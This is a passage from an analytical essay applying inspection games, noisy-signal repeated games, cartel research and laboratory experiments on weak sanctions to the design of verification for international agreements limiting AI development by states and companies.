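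The same reasoning applies to the one-round game. Suppose ten AI companies each face that game's payoffs, inspections always find violations, and inspectors can visit two companies a round. If they spread their visits over all ten, each company faces a 20% chance of inspection, half of what deterrence requires, and all ten violate. If they announce that they will visit only five of the companies, each of those five faces a 40% chance and has nothing to gain from violating, so five companies comply instead of none, with the same number of inspections.

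Concentrating checks on one group works only if its members know about the checks, since otherwise the checks cannot change what they do. They must also be unable to move to the group that nobody checks, which is why the example uses eye colour. And checking must have little effect at low levels and a larger effect at higher ones. If each extra check deters fewer people than the one before, Eeckhout and colleagues find that equal treatment is best. When equal treatment is not best, the police generally need no more than two levels of checking.

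Eeckhout and colleagues apply the theory to speeding in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced radar controls for particular stretches of road at particular times. Their data for 2000 to 2003 cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. They compared speeding under announced controls with speeding elsewhere to estimate how much speeding a little more enforcement would deter. They estimated that the value of the lives saved would be close to the cost of the extra enforcement.

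For AI agreements, the condition about moving between groups matters most. Ten rival companies cannot easily hand their forbidden training runs to one another, but a single state that controls ten data centres can move the work to the five that inspectors ignore. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had the same problem when they visited only declared sites.

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) finds that a larger budget can leave an inspector worse off when the violator can choose among sites. In its example, violating at the best of seven sites is worth 30 to the violator, and violating at the second best is worth 25. Each unit of inspection lowers a site's value by 1. An inspector with a budget of 5 spends all of it on the best site, where all the violations happen. With slightly more than 5, the two sites become equally attractive, and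 the violator moves a third of its violations to the second site, where there is hardly any inspection. The inspector's return drops from 50 to about 33 and recovers to 50 only when the budget reaches 7.5.

These returns leave out the damage a violation itself does, so the comparison is sound only if that damage is about the same at every site. The comparison also concerns the inspector's payoff. The violator never gains from a larger inspection budget, but is still certain to violate somewhere until the budget reaches 122, which is enough to remove the temptation at all seven sites.

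Limits on access can make that level unattainable. In a second example, Deutsch and colleagues cap inspection effort at two of the sites. Violating at one of them remains worth at least 10 however large the budget is, and spending beyond 55 has no effect. In a letter to the biologist Matthew Meselson, Avenhaus (1988) described a related theorem, in which inspection effort beyond a certain point does not raise the probability of detecting an illegal action. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would probably create such a cap.

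### When the evidence comes in degrees

In the games so far, an inspection either proves a violation or finds nothing. O'Neill criticises this assumption, which officials as well as theorists commonly made. In 1979, the US intelligence community rated verification systems by their chance of detecting a violation, without accounting for false alarms. It called a system "high confidence" if that chance was at least 90%, and "low" if it was between 10% and 50%.

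O'Neill describes a monitoring system by a curve. An observer chooses how much evidence to require before accusing, and each choice gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Requiring less evidence raises both rates. The curve plots these pairs, and its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of evidence that is just strong enough to trigger an accusation. Two governments with the same satellites have the same curve, but they may choose different points on it because they differ in what they expect and what they fear. One system is better than another if its curve gives a higher hit rate at every false alarm rate.

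The game is between an inspected state and an observer. The state knows how much it would gain from undetected cheating, a value A between 0 and 1. The observer knows only that every value in this range is equally likely. The state gets 0 if it complies, whether or not the observer accuses it, and −1 if it cheats and the observer accuses it. If the observer accuses a cheating state with probability h, the state's expected payoff from cheating is A × (1 − h) − h, so it cheats when A is greater than h/(1 − h). The observer wants to avoid both false accusations and missed violations.

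To keep the mathematics simple, the examples use tests that return only "guilty" or "innocent". After either reading, the observer may accuse always, sometimes or never. The table compares two pairs of tests. The first six rows are from O'Neill or follow directly from the equilibrium, and the last is calculated using Bayes' rule.

| | First example, old test | First example, better test | Second example, old test | Second example, better test |
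|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" readings when the state cheats | 30% | 76% | 44% | 46% |
| "Guilty" readings when the state complies | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Accusations after a "guilty" reading | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that a cheat faces accusation | 32% | 47% | 47% | 46% |
| Chance that a compliant state faces accusation | 22% | 6% | 24% | 10% |
| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
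| Chance that a "guilty" reading is correct | 63% | 50% | 24% | 43% |

### A better test that leaves more doubt

In the first example, the better test has the same hit and false alarm rates as the detector in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule. It cuts cheating from 53% to 12%. But after a "guilty" result, the observer can be only 50% sure that the state has cheated, down from 63% with the old test. The observer knows that few states would cheat against such a good test, so it has more reason to suspect a false alarm.

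The figure is exactly 50% because, in this example, a false accusation is as bad for the observer as a missed violation, so it wants to accuse only if cheating is more likely than not. If it accused after every "guilty" reading from the better test, a cheat would face a 76% chance of accusation and no state would cheat. Every "guilty" reading would then be false, so the observer would have no reason to accuse. But if it ignored every "guilty" reading, states would cheat again. It ends up accusing after 62% of "guilty" readings, which it will do only if accusing and not accusing are equally good for it, and they are equally good when the chance of cheating is 50%.

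Commitment would help here too. An observer bound to accuse after 66% of "guilty" readings would raise a cheater's chance of being accused to one half, which is enough to deter even the most tempted state. The observer's average payoff would rise from about 0.77 to 0.93. But every state it accused would have complied, and the observer would know this each time. It is hard to imagine a government keeping such a promise, which lends some support to O'Neill's doubts about commitment.

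O'Neill wrote in response to the Reagan administration, whose officials wanted verification with as little ambiguity as possible. In 1987, the administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms treaties, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, replied to each. By O'Neill's count, six of the disagreements were mainly about the facts and two were about what the treaty language meant. Opponents of arms control could present such doubts as proof that the treaties were badly made. In the model, some doubt remains even under a good system, and an observer's confidence after an alarm is a poor guide to how well the system deters.

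Doubt could still be harmful outside the model. The model's observer gets a poor result from one round and nothing more happens, but a government that sees a 50% chance that a rival is conducting a secret training run might start its own.

### A better test with more cheating

In the second example, a better test reduces compliance. The observer considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, so it accuses whenever it thinks the chance of cheating is above 1 in 11. The old test clears only 80% of compliant states, so an "innocent" reading gives only weak reassurance, and the observer accuses after about 5% of "innocent" readings as well as every "guilty" one. The better test clears 90% of compliant states, so the observer trusts "innocent" readings more and accuses after only 0.3% of them.

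Compliant states benefit most, as their chance of being falsely accused falls from 24% to 10%. But a cheat's chance of being accused also falls slightly, from 46.7% to 46.2%, because the observer's extra caution outweighs the test's small improvement at catching cheats. A few more states then find cheating worthwhile, so the cheating rate rises from 12.5% to 14.3%.

O'Neill reports that both sides nevertheless prefer the better test. The observer's expected payoff rises from 0.133 to 0.154, and the inspected state's from 0.067 to 0.077. The observer's figures seem to contain a slip, since they can be reproduced only by counting a missed violation as a gain. In a recalculation from the model, the inspected state's payoff still rises, from about 0.004 to 0.005, and the observer breaks even with both tests. But if the observer values a correct accusation even slightly more than a false one,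 as most governments surely would, it gains as well. A change in monitoring can therefore lower compliance and still leave both sides better off, though the gains are much smaller than the published ones.

The benefit may even be larger than the model shows, because the model leaves out the harm a false accusation does to the accused state. A government that had to open a military data centre to disprove an accusation would care a great deal about the fall from 24% to 10%.

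O'Neill calls a test "sluggish" if it needs a lot of evidence to produce a "guilty" reading but is very credible when it does. Such tests suit cautious observers. Adding a second step can make a system both better and more sluggish. For example, a treaty could let inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever a seismic network detects a possible nuclear explosion. False alarms would almost disappear, although some explosions would still go undetected. An AI agreement would have the same effect if it let inspectors enter any building whose power use suggested training, and allowed an accusation only after they had examined the computers. This added step should reduce false accusations, but it may not reduce cheating.

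Graded evidence also changes the earlier result that penalties affect only the inspection rate. O'Neill proves that states cheat less when cheating becomes harder or more expensive, even though the observer responds by demanding stronger evidence before it accuses. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators doubted that it was a nuclear test because the sea there would have been inconveniently rough. Others could have replied that an unlikely site is a good place to hide one. In the model, the added difficulty makes a test less likely overall. With smoothly graded evidence, the same equations imply that heavier penalties also reduce cheating. The earlier result therefore depends on the all-or-nothing choices of the one-round game, and a treaty designer should not rely on it.

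### When it is better not to check

Both games assume a state that would cheat if it could get away with it. Weissenberger considers an observer that doesn't know whether its partner always complies, always violates or can be deterred by monitoring. If the partner can probably be deterred, the observer should choose a standard of evidence that deters cheating with as few accusations as possible, because it gains nothing by challenging a compliant partner.

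This means the best standard only just deters cheating. If the observer is slightly more reluctant to accuse, the partner starts to cheat and the observer's payoff drops sharply. Weissenberger therefore considers it natural to accuse somewhat more readily than the calculation suggests.

If the partner is very likely to comply anyway, the observer may do best not to verify at all, because an alarm would almost certainly be false and acting on it could damage the relationship. This is the clearest case in these models where monitoring does worse than trust. It probably applies to few AI agreements between rivals, because governments that trusted each other this much would have had less reason to race.

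The inspected side may also try to spoil the evidence. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a weak country that may be building a bomb and a strong one that may attack it. The weak country can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but doing so hurts its pride and exposes military secrets. If it refuses, the strong country must rely on imperfect intelligence.

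When the weak country expects this intelligence to be good, it rarely builds a bomb, and a strong country whose intelligence is in fact only moderate will ignore a report of one. When the weak country expects the intelligence to be poor, it builds more often, and the strong country attacks after every report of a bomb. If the intelligence is poor enough, the strong country attacks even after a report that there is no bomb. More precise intelligence helps the strong country and sometimes the weak one.

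Better jamming technology hurts the weak country that owns it. The strong country knows that its own reports are less reliable and attacks more readily, so the weak country becomes more likely to open its facilities. Biran and colleagues find that the weak country would do better to give up jamming altogether if it could credibly promise to.

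## Repeated agreements with noisy signals

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking a promise to the other. The inspection games included a penalty for getting caught but did not specify who would impose it. If two governments face the same choice month after month, they can impose the penalty themselves, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats.

With perfect evidence, this threat does almost no harm, because neither side ever has to carry it out. If the payoffs in the AI pause model are read as monthly amounts, each side gets 2.5 when both comply and 1.0 when both race, and a side that cheats while the other complies gets an extra 0.7. A cheat gains that 0.7 once and then loses 1.5 a month for as long as the race lasts. A government will therefore comply if it gives each month at least a third of the weight of the one before.

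When evidence of cheating is noisy, the parties to an agreement must sometimes carry out their threatened punishment even though no one has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or only that customers bought less, so the firms agree to compete freely for a fixed time whenever the price falls below a certain level. This threat deters every firm from cheating, so weak demand causes all of the price wars. The firms know this but still carry out the threat, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

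Similarly, in an AI agreement with an error-prone sensor, any punishment strong enough to deter violations would fall only on states that had complied.

In O'Neill's one-round game, an observer that was sure of compliance had no reason to accuse. A repeated agreement avoids this problem. Once an alarm suspends cooperation, each government expects the other to race, and its best response is to race too. The punishment is therefore believable even when both governments think the alarm was false.

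### What false alarms cost

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, calculated how much of the benefit of cooperation these punishments destroy. The best payoff that each side can get is

cooperative payoff − gain from cheating / (likelihood ratio − 1)

To see why, let h be the monthly hit rate, f the monthly false alarm rate and P the loss that each side expects to suffer after an alarm. Cheating for a month raises the chance of an alarm from f to h. It therefore costs the cheat (h − f) × P on average, and this must be at least 0.7 to deter. A larger P would only waste more, so the best agreement sets P at 0.7/(h − f). Compliant governments still set off false alarms at rate f, and their average monthly loss is

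f × P = 0.7 × f / (h − f) = 0.7 / (h/f − 1)

The formula holds when both sides see the same signals and an alarm does not show which of them cheated, so the punishment falls on both equally. Both sides must also always act alike, never choose at random between complying and cheating, and care enough about the future for the loss of cooperation to amount to P. The result must also be higher than the payoff from racing. Otherwise, the best they can do is race from the start.

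A detector with a 30% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate, like the old test in O'Neill's first example, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The best payoff is then 2.5 − 0.7/0.5, or 1.1. Without monitoring, the governments would race and get 1.0, so the detector makes them worse off if it costs each of them more than 0.1 a month. The better test from the same example has a 76% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate. Its likelihood ratio of 7.6 gives a payoff of about 2.39, so the governments would gain from buying it if it cost each of them less than about 1.39 a month.

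The table adds O'Neill's second pair of tests and one detector slightly too poor to use. The last two columns assume that governments value each month 1% less than the one before.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff to each, before monitoring costs | Length of race after each alarm | Share of time in compliance, with later months counting less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
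| 29% | 20% | 1.45 | 1.00 | Permanent race from the start | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.10 | 122 months | 7% |
| 44% | 20% | 2.2 | 1.92 | 3.3 months | 61% |
| 46% | 10% | 4.6 | 2.31 | 1.5 months | 87% |
| 76% | 10% | 7.6 | 2.39 | 0.8 months | 93% |

With the 30% detector, the first false alarm comes after five months on average and leads to ten years of racing. With the 76% detector, false alarms come about every ten months, and each leads to less than a month of racing. In both cases, nobody cheats while the agreement is in force, so all the lost compliance comes from the punishments.

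Even the 30% detector produces more compliance than no monitoring, since without evidence these governments would always race. Welfare can still fall below its level without monitoring, but only because monitoring costs money. But if the governments would have trusted each other without a sensor, adding one and agreeing to act on its alarms could lower both compliance and welfare.

The repeated agreement can sustain cooperation only if the likelihood ratio is above about 1.47. Whether it meets this deterrence threshold depends more on how accurate the monitoring is than on how much of it there is. If inspectors run the 76% test in only one month out of ten, chosen at random, the monthly hit rate falls to 7.6% and the false alarm rate to 1%, but the likelihood ratio stays at 7.6 and the best payoff stays at 2.39. Punishments have to be ten times as heavy, however, which requires more patience.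 Each government must value a month at least 88% as much as the one before, compared with 43% when inspectors test every month.

A negotiator who has to save money should therefore cut the number of checks before cutting their quality. Gan's model, which has no false alarms, instead emphasizes the number of checks over their quality. The two models fit different violations. Occasional accurate checks can deter a small breach that a government might repeat for years, because the government still has plenty of future cooperation to lose even if the breach is discovered late. They deter a secret dash for a decisive lead only if they produce a finding within the response window.

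Punishments are also harder to keep short in an AI agreement than in a cartel. Firms can end a price war and return to high prices. But two governments that resume frontier training for a month may build systems they cannot undo, so even a short race set off by a false alarm could do permanent damage. The formula leaves this out, so it probably underestimates the accuracy an AI agreement would need.

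### Releasing evidence in batches

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also found that governments may cooperate more if they see the evidence later. Suppose an inspectorate keeps the 30% detector's monthly readings secret for two months and then publishes both, and the governments agree to punish only if both readings were alarms.

If both governments comply, the chance of two alarms is 20% × 20%, or 4%. If one cheats in a single month, the chance rises to 30% × 20%, or 6%. Cheating still multiplies the chance of punishment by 1.5, so deterring it still requires a loss of 1.4. But the governments now incur that loss once every two months, so their average loss falls to 0.7 a month and the payoff rises from 1.1 to about 1.8. Cheating in both months is even less attractive, because it doubles the gain but raises the chance of punishment by five percentage points, while cheating in one month raises it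 by only two.

The scheme fails if the governments see the first reading early, so the inspectorate that works for them has to withhold it. If they knew the first month was clean, they would also know that no punishment could follow, and both would cheat in the second month.

If governments are patient enough, a batch of n months cuts the average monthly loss to about 1/n of its original size. But longer batches also make punishment rarer, so it has to be heavier. In a three-month batch, compliant governments see three alarms only 0.8% of the time. For governments that value each month 1% less than the one before, even a permanent race would then be too weak a threat, so two months is the longest batch that works under this rule.

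Reacting very quickly can also destroy cooperation when governments rely on proofs of compliance rather than alarms about violations. A day's data contains fewer alarms than a month's, but each alarm is equally strong evidence of cheating. A lack of proof, however, is weaker evidence of cheating over a shorter period. Suppose a compliant government produces a convincing proof of compliance once a month on average, and a cheating one once every two months. A month without proof has a probability of 37% under compliance and 61% under cheating, a likelihood ratio of about 1.65, which is enough for some cooperation. For a day without proof, the probabilities are about 97% and 98%. That ratio is only 1.02, so governments that responded day by day could not cooperate at all.

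For AI, the obvious objection to batches is that they delay the response to a breakout. If an inspectorate held back evidence of one for two months, it would use up two months of the time available to respond. Batches make more sense for minor or ambiguous findings, such as slight discrepancies in chip counts, than for signs of a large forbidden training run.

The benefit of withholding evidence also depends on not knowing who cheated. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that patient parties gain little from withholding evidence if the signals distinguish one side's violations from the other's. The parties can then punish by transferring value, so an accused government could, for example, give up part of its compute allowance to its rival. After a false accusation, one side loses roughly what the other gains, and these transfers largely cancel out over time,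 whereas a race destroys value for both sides.

With the 76% detector, a transfer worth about 1.06 would deter cheating. With the 30% detector, the transfer would have to be worth 7, nearly five months of the accused government's benefit from cooperation, and that government might prefer leaving the agreement to paying. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that pooling evidence makes it more accurate but requires larger rewards and punishments, which leave less room for transfers. For patient parties, the two effects nearly cancel.

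Most proposed compute monitoring would show whose site set off the alarm. The formula of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce is therefore too bleak for such monitoring, provided that governments can agree on something to transfer. The formula is more accurate for evidence that can't clearly be attributed to one party, such as a large batch of smuggled chips that inspectors cannot trace to a buyer.

### Whether better information can hurt

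Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proves that better information cannot shrink the set of payoffs that parties can sustain when they act only on public signals. Kandori uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second.

The 76% detector is better than the 30% detector in this sense. Suppose two governments with the better detector agree to treat a random 34% of its alarms, and a random 18% of its clean readings, as alarms. The resulting signal has a 30% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate, like the worse detector. The governments can therefore do anything with the better detector that they could do with the worse one, and usually more.

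This also holds for the tests in O'Neill's second example. The better test there meets Blackwell's standard, and switching to it in a repeated agreement raises the best payoff from 1.92 to 2.31. The same switch led to slightly more cheating in O'Neill's example because the observer there decides afresh after each reading and cannot promise to ignore part of what it learns.

The theorem concerns what governments could achieve, leaving out the cost of monitoring. It does not guarantee that they will use a better sensor well. Two governments that replaced the 30% detector with the 76% one but kept their rule of racing for ten years after each alarm would lose most of the improvement. Experiments are needed to test whether real people respond sensibly to noisy evidence.

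The proof also fails when parties have private information, because, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) point out in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, nobody can force a firm to act on a noisier version of what it alone has seen. The known exceptions to Kandori's result all involve private information.

*Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) studies a case where the signals are public, but each player also knows its own past actions and can take them into account. An example with invented numbers illustrates how this helps. Suppose the chance of an alarm is 5% if neither government cheats, 7% if one does and 60% if both do. If both are complying and one starts to cheat, the chance rises only from 5% to 7%. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which is too low to sustain cooperation through public signals alone.

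In another strategy, each government secretly cheats in a small, random share of months and starts racing only after an alarm in a month when it was cheating. In those months, the chance of an alarm is 7% if the rival complied and 60% if it did not, a likelihood ratio of about 8.6, so each government can use its own violations to test whether the other is complying. If both are patient enough, the payoff comes close to 2.41.

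If the chance of an alarm after a lone violation falls from 7% to 6%, the detector becomes less sensitive, but the ratio in the test months rises to 10 and the payoff rises to about 2.42. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) constructs a prisoners' dilemma in which this paradox is much stronger, with the best payoffs approaching those of full cooperation as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' hidden actions.

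This exception matters little for AI agreements. The invented example works only if the alarm responds far more to a second violation than to the first. A power meter at a Chinese data centre gives the same reading whatever American laboratories are doing, so an American government would learn nothing extra by cheating. A legislature is also unlikely to ratify a treaty that works only if both sides sometimes secretly break it.

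Kamada and Kominers (2010), in *Information can wreck cooperation*, give an exception that is easier to imagine in practice. In their model, players monitor each other privately, and the quality of their observations changes over time. The payoffs they can sustain may shrink if they learn more about what their opponents can see.

A government that does not know when its rival's sensors are working has to behave as if they might be on. If it learns which months they are off, it can cheat in those months. In the one-round inspection game with perfect inspections, a 40% chance of a visit was just enough to deter cheating. A state that found out each time whether inspectors were coming would comply in the 40% of rounds with a visit and violate in the other 60%, even though inspections were as frequent and accurate as before. An AI inspectorate should therefore disclose how good its sensors are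 on average but keep outages and satellite schedules secret.

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about one another. In the cartel for isostatic graphite, an industrial material, firms passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so they saw only the total. In the plasterboard and copper plumbing tube cartels, firms sent their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregates.

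Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this with a model in which each firm keeps to its home market. A firm can easily detect entry into its market without detailed sales data, so the data would barely help enforcement. But it would show a firm when demand in a rival's market was high and entering it would be most profitable. More information generally makes cheating easier to detect and helps members adapt their agreement to changing conditions, but it also helps a cheat choose when to break the agreement. Only the last effect remains in the home-market model. When all three are present, examples in the paper suggest that more patient firms should share more information. Actual cartels that divided up markets were somewhat more likely to share only coarse data, but Sugaya and Wolitzky call the statistical support weak.

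Detailed compute reports could create the same temptation. If a government could see that its rival's largest cluster was down for repairs, it would know that the rival would find it unusually hard to respond to a secret advance. An inspectorate could collect the full data and tell governments only whether anyone had exceeded the limits. The data would still help detect violations, while potential cheats would lose most of its benefit, though governments would have to trust the inspectorate.

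### More than two parties

An agreement among twenty companies or states needs more evidence than one between two, especially if everyone shares the punishment. Suppose each compliant party has a 5% chance a month of an accident that looks like a violation, and a cheat has a 95% chance of producing visible signs. Inspectors report only whether they have seen signs of a violation anywhere, and any alarm suspends the whole agreement. With the same payoffs as before for each party, the formula gives these results:

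| Number of parties | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9.8 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.4 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| 22 | 68% | 1.45 | 1.00 (race) |

Cooperation fails in the last row because, with 22 parties, somebody has an accident in most months, so one more violation hardly changes the chance of an alarm. The inspectors are as good at spotting signs of a violation there as in the first row.

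The parties could instead agree to punish only when all of them appear to have cheated at the same time. That would restore a likelihood ratio of 19, but if ten parties all complied, false alarms would trigger punishment only about once in ten trillion months. Punishment that unlikely would have to be extraordinarily severe to influence anyone.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove general versions of both points in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. They measure information by channel capacity, the most that one round of signals can reduce uncertainty about what the parties did. For a given level of patience, the capacity needed for cooperation grows in proportion to the number of parties. If capacity per party is much smaller than the rate at which the parties discount the future, the parties behave nearly as they would if they met only once.

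A single overall statistic, such as world chip sales or a region's total electricity use, carries about the same amount of information no matter how many parties sign an agreement. If the agreement relies on such a statistic, the patience its members need grows in proportion to their number. Separate sensors for each party avoid this because each new member adds a separate signal.

Inspectors can audit a random selection of parties each month, rather than everyone, and publish exactly what each one did. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that no other way of using the same amount of information could do much better, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of parties. But the punishment must fall on the party that the audit catches. If everyone is punished together, the patience that cooperation requires grows almost exponentially with the size of the group, even if inspectors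 see every party's conduct perfectly.

One of their examples is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales and can impound rule-breakers' syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. It does not threaten to flood the market with cheap syrup whenever one farmer cheats. An AI agreement in which any violation ends the restrictions for everyone relies on the kind of threat the federation avoids. That threat may work between two superpowers, but it would be a poor way to discipline dozens of companies.

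These results assume that errors affect each party independently, so they do not cover a faulty software update that sets off every sensor at once. They also concern the average temptation across the group. In another of the paper's examples, a seller can cut quality at the expense of many buyers, and no buyer can gain by breaking the arrangement. Monitoring the seller is enough, no matter how many buyers there are. Likewise, if a hundred states sign a limit on large training runs and only three have the chips to break it, inspectors need roughly as much evidence as they would for a treaty among those three.

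## Laboratory experiments on weak sanctions and mistaken evidence

The models so far assume that governments calculate what they would gain by cheating and make the best use of the evidence they have. Many people in laboratory experiments do neither. Some keep a promise when nobody checks it but break it when a small fine applies, and others punish on evidence they know is unreliable.

### A small fine that reduced cooperation

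*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) provides the most direct evidence that weak monitoring can lead to less compliance than no monitoring. Participants played managers of manufacturing plants that emitted a toxic gas. Under pressure from environmentalists and hoping to avoid legislation, the industry had agreed to run scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, 80% of the time. Each plant could save money by running them less, but if most plants did so, the legislation would follow and cost the whole industry far more.

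Some managers learned that nobody would inspect them. Others faced a 5% chance of being caught and fined $50,000 if they broke the agreement. A third group faced a more than 50% chance of being caught and a fine of $2 million.

Under weak inspections, the average penalty for cheating was $2,500. That was too small to matter to a manager who cared only about money, but it should not have made cheating more attractive. Yet in both of the first two studies, participants cooperated less under weak inspections than under none. In the second study, participants tended to see the choice as an ethical decision when there were no inspections, and most cooperated, but they tended to see it as a business decision when there were inspections and fines.

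Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this in two steps. The presence of a sanction first affects what kind of decision people think they face (a "signalling effect"). That in turn affects how they decide, including whether they consider the size of the penalty at all (a "processing effect"). A manager who sees an ethical question asks what the plant owes its neighbours, while one who sees a business question compares $2,500 with the cost of running the scrubbers and switches them off. The third study supported the second step.

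The same account explains why cooperation, after dipping under weak sanctions, can recover under strong ones. The manager still treats the choice as a business decision, but the average penalty is more than $1 million, so the calculation favours the scrubbers.

The strong condition raised the chance of detection at least tenfold and the fine fortyfold, so the comparison cannot show whether more inspections with the same small fine would have restored cooperation. The plant was also imaginary, and people may find it easier to do the right thing when somebody else's money pays for it. If so, the study overstates how many real managers would keep an unmonitored promise.

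A weak sanction can undermine only the cooperation that exists without it. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Norbert Kerr and colleagues let groups discuss a shared problem and make commitments, then visibly destroyed the videotape of the discussion so that nobody could hold the participants to what they had said. About two-thirds kept their word anyway. But Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) found that decentralized voluntary agreements did not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment. Where promises achieve so little by themselves, weak monitoring has little cooperation to undermine.

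### Whether other weak penalties do the same

The best-known parallel is a field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), of ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. More parents then came late, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine. The staff could always see who was late, so the fine did not change the chance of detection. Parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy.

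In the experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one player had 120 points and chose how many to pass to a second player, who received double. The second player could first insist on a minimum. When the available minimum was 5 or 10 points, players held to it passed on less, on average, than players left free to choose. When it was 20, they passed on more. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the 5- and 10-point versions four times. They also found that many people give less when someone controls them, but the effect was usually too small to make control backfire overall.

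These experiments change the penalty or the minimum while detection stays the same. Chui and Grieder (2019) observe that most experiments similarly vary whether punishment exists or how severe it is, and far fewer vary the chance of an investigation. *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation* (Xiao and Houser, 2006) is an exception.

They used a public goods game, the usual laboratory version of the prisoners' dilemma for more than two players. In each of 30 rounds, four players received 10 experimental dollars each and divided them between a private account and a group account. Every dollar in the group account paid half a dollar to each of the four players. A contributor therefore lost 50 cents on each dollar contributed, while the group made a net gain of one dollar.

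In some groups, each round had a 50% chance of a check, in which the lowest contributor lost up to 10% of that round's earnings. If the other three players contributed everything, a player earned 25 by keeping everything and 20 by contributing everything. The fine took back at most 2.5 of that extra 5, or 1.25 on average, so keeping everything would have earned more even if every round had been checked.

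When only the offender learned of the fine, contributions were lower than in groups without fines in every one of the 30 rounds. Players contributed their full 10 dollars 3% of the time, compared with 34% without fines. Raising the chance of a check from 50% to 100% gave almost the same result. More monitoring does not help when the penalty is too small to deter, and here it did not reverse the drop in contributions that the penalty had caused.

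Fines did raise contributions when they were announced to the whole group. Members learned that a low contributor had lost money, but not which one, and they contributed more than groups without fines in 26 of the 30 rounds. Xiao and Houser think the announcement reminded everyone of the norm. Only six groups played each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an inspectorate that can impose only small penalties has some reason to publish them.

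Players in every version saw a list of what the others in their group had contributed. The experiment therefore varied the chance that a low contribution would cost money without changing the information players had.

Researchers agree less about why weak penalties backfire. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson also found that weak punishment, announced in advance, reduced cooperation below its level without punishment. But they found little sign that people deliberately underperformed out of spite, and they doubt that a loss of goodwill is exactly the cause. Part of the problem came from the punishers, who showed less trust when they had the power to punish. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a government that restrained itself less because it could rely on inspectors.

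Weak enforcement can also discourage people from reporting evidence of misconduct. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire (2023)* describes a laboratory experiment with a simulated company where employees could report misconduct, but it was punished mildly and hesitantly. Almost nobody reported anything, and misconduct was more common than in a company with no reporting system. An AI company that set up a hotline for breaches of a compute limit but did little about the reports might get the same result.

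People often obey rules even when inspections are rare. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested a scheme that divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines. A firm moves between the groups according to its record, so it has a reason to comply even where the immediate penalty is small. Compliance in the laboratory changed less sharply than the theory predicts, and a simple model in which people sometimes miss their best option explains the difference.

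This makes the change in behavior at the deterrence threshold less abrupt than in Gan's model. Decision-makers like those in the laboratory would comply some of the time below the threshold and cheat some of the time above it. An agreement slightly below the threshold would therefore lose less than the model implies, and one slightly above it would be less safe than the model implies.

### Punishing on a faulty record

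The other danger is that parties punish someone who has complied. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012), 339 subjects at the University of New South Wales played a public goods game in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and either kept or contributed all of them. A contribution gave 10 tokens to each member of the group, so each player earned 30 if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

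In half of the versions, the public record was sometimes wrong. It had a 10% chance of showing that a player who contributed had not, but it always correctly showed when a player kept the tokens. In compute-monitoring terms, the hit rate was 100% and the false alarm rate was 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The players knew these odds, but they learned their true earnings only at the end, so they could not use those earnings to correct the record.

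In some groups, players could also punish each other after seeing the record, by spending up to five points on each of the other players. With regular punishment, each point spent took three from the target, up to what the target had earned in that round. With strong punishment, each point spent took six, with no limit. The table shows averages per round.

| | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, faulty record | Net earnings, accurate record | Net earnings, faulty record |
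|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular punishment | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

Each step up in punishment raised contributions, whether or not the record was accurate. With an accurate record, earnings rose too. With a faulty record and regular punishment, contributions more than doubled but earnings fell to 19.1, less than the 20 that players would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. At that level of contributions, they would have earned about 24.8 without the losses from punishment, which came to 5.7 counting both what punishers spent and what targets lost.

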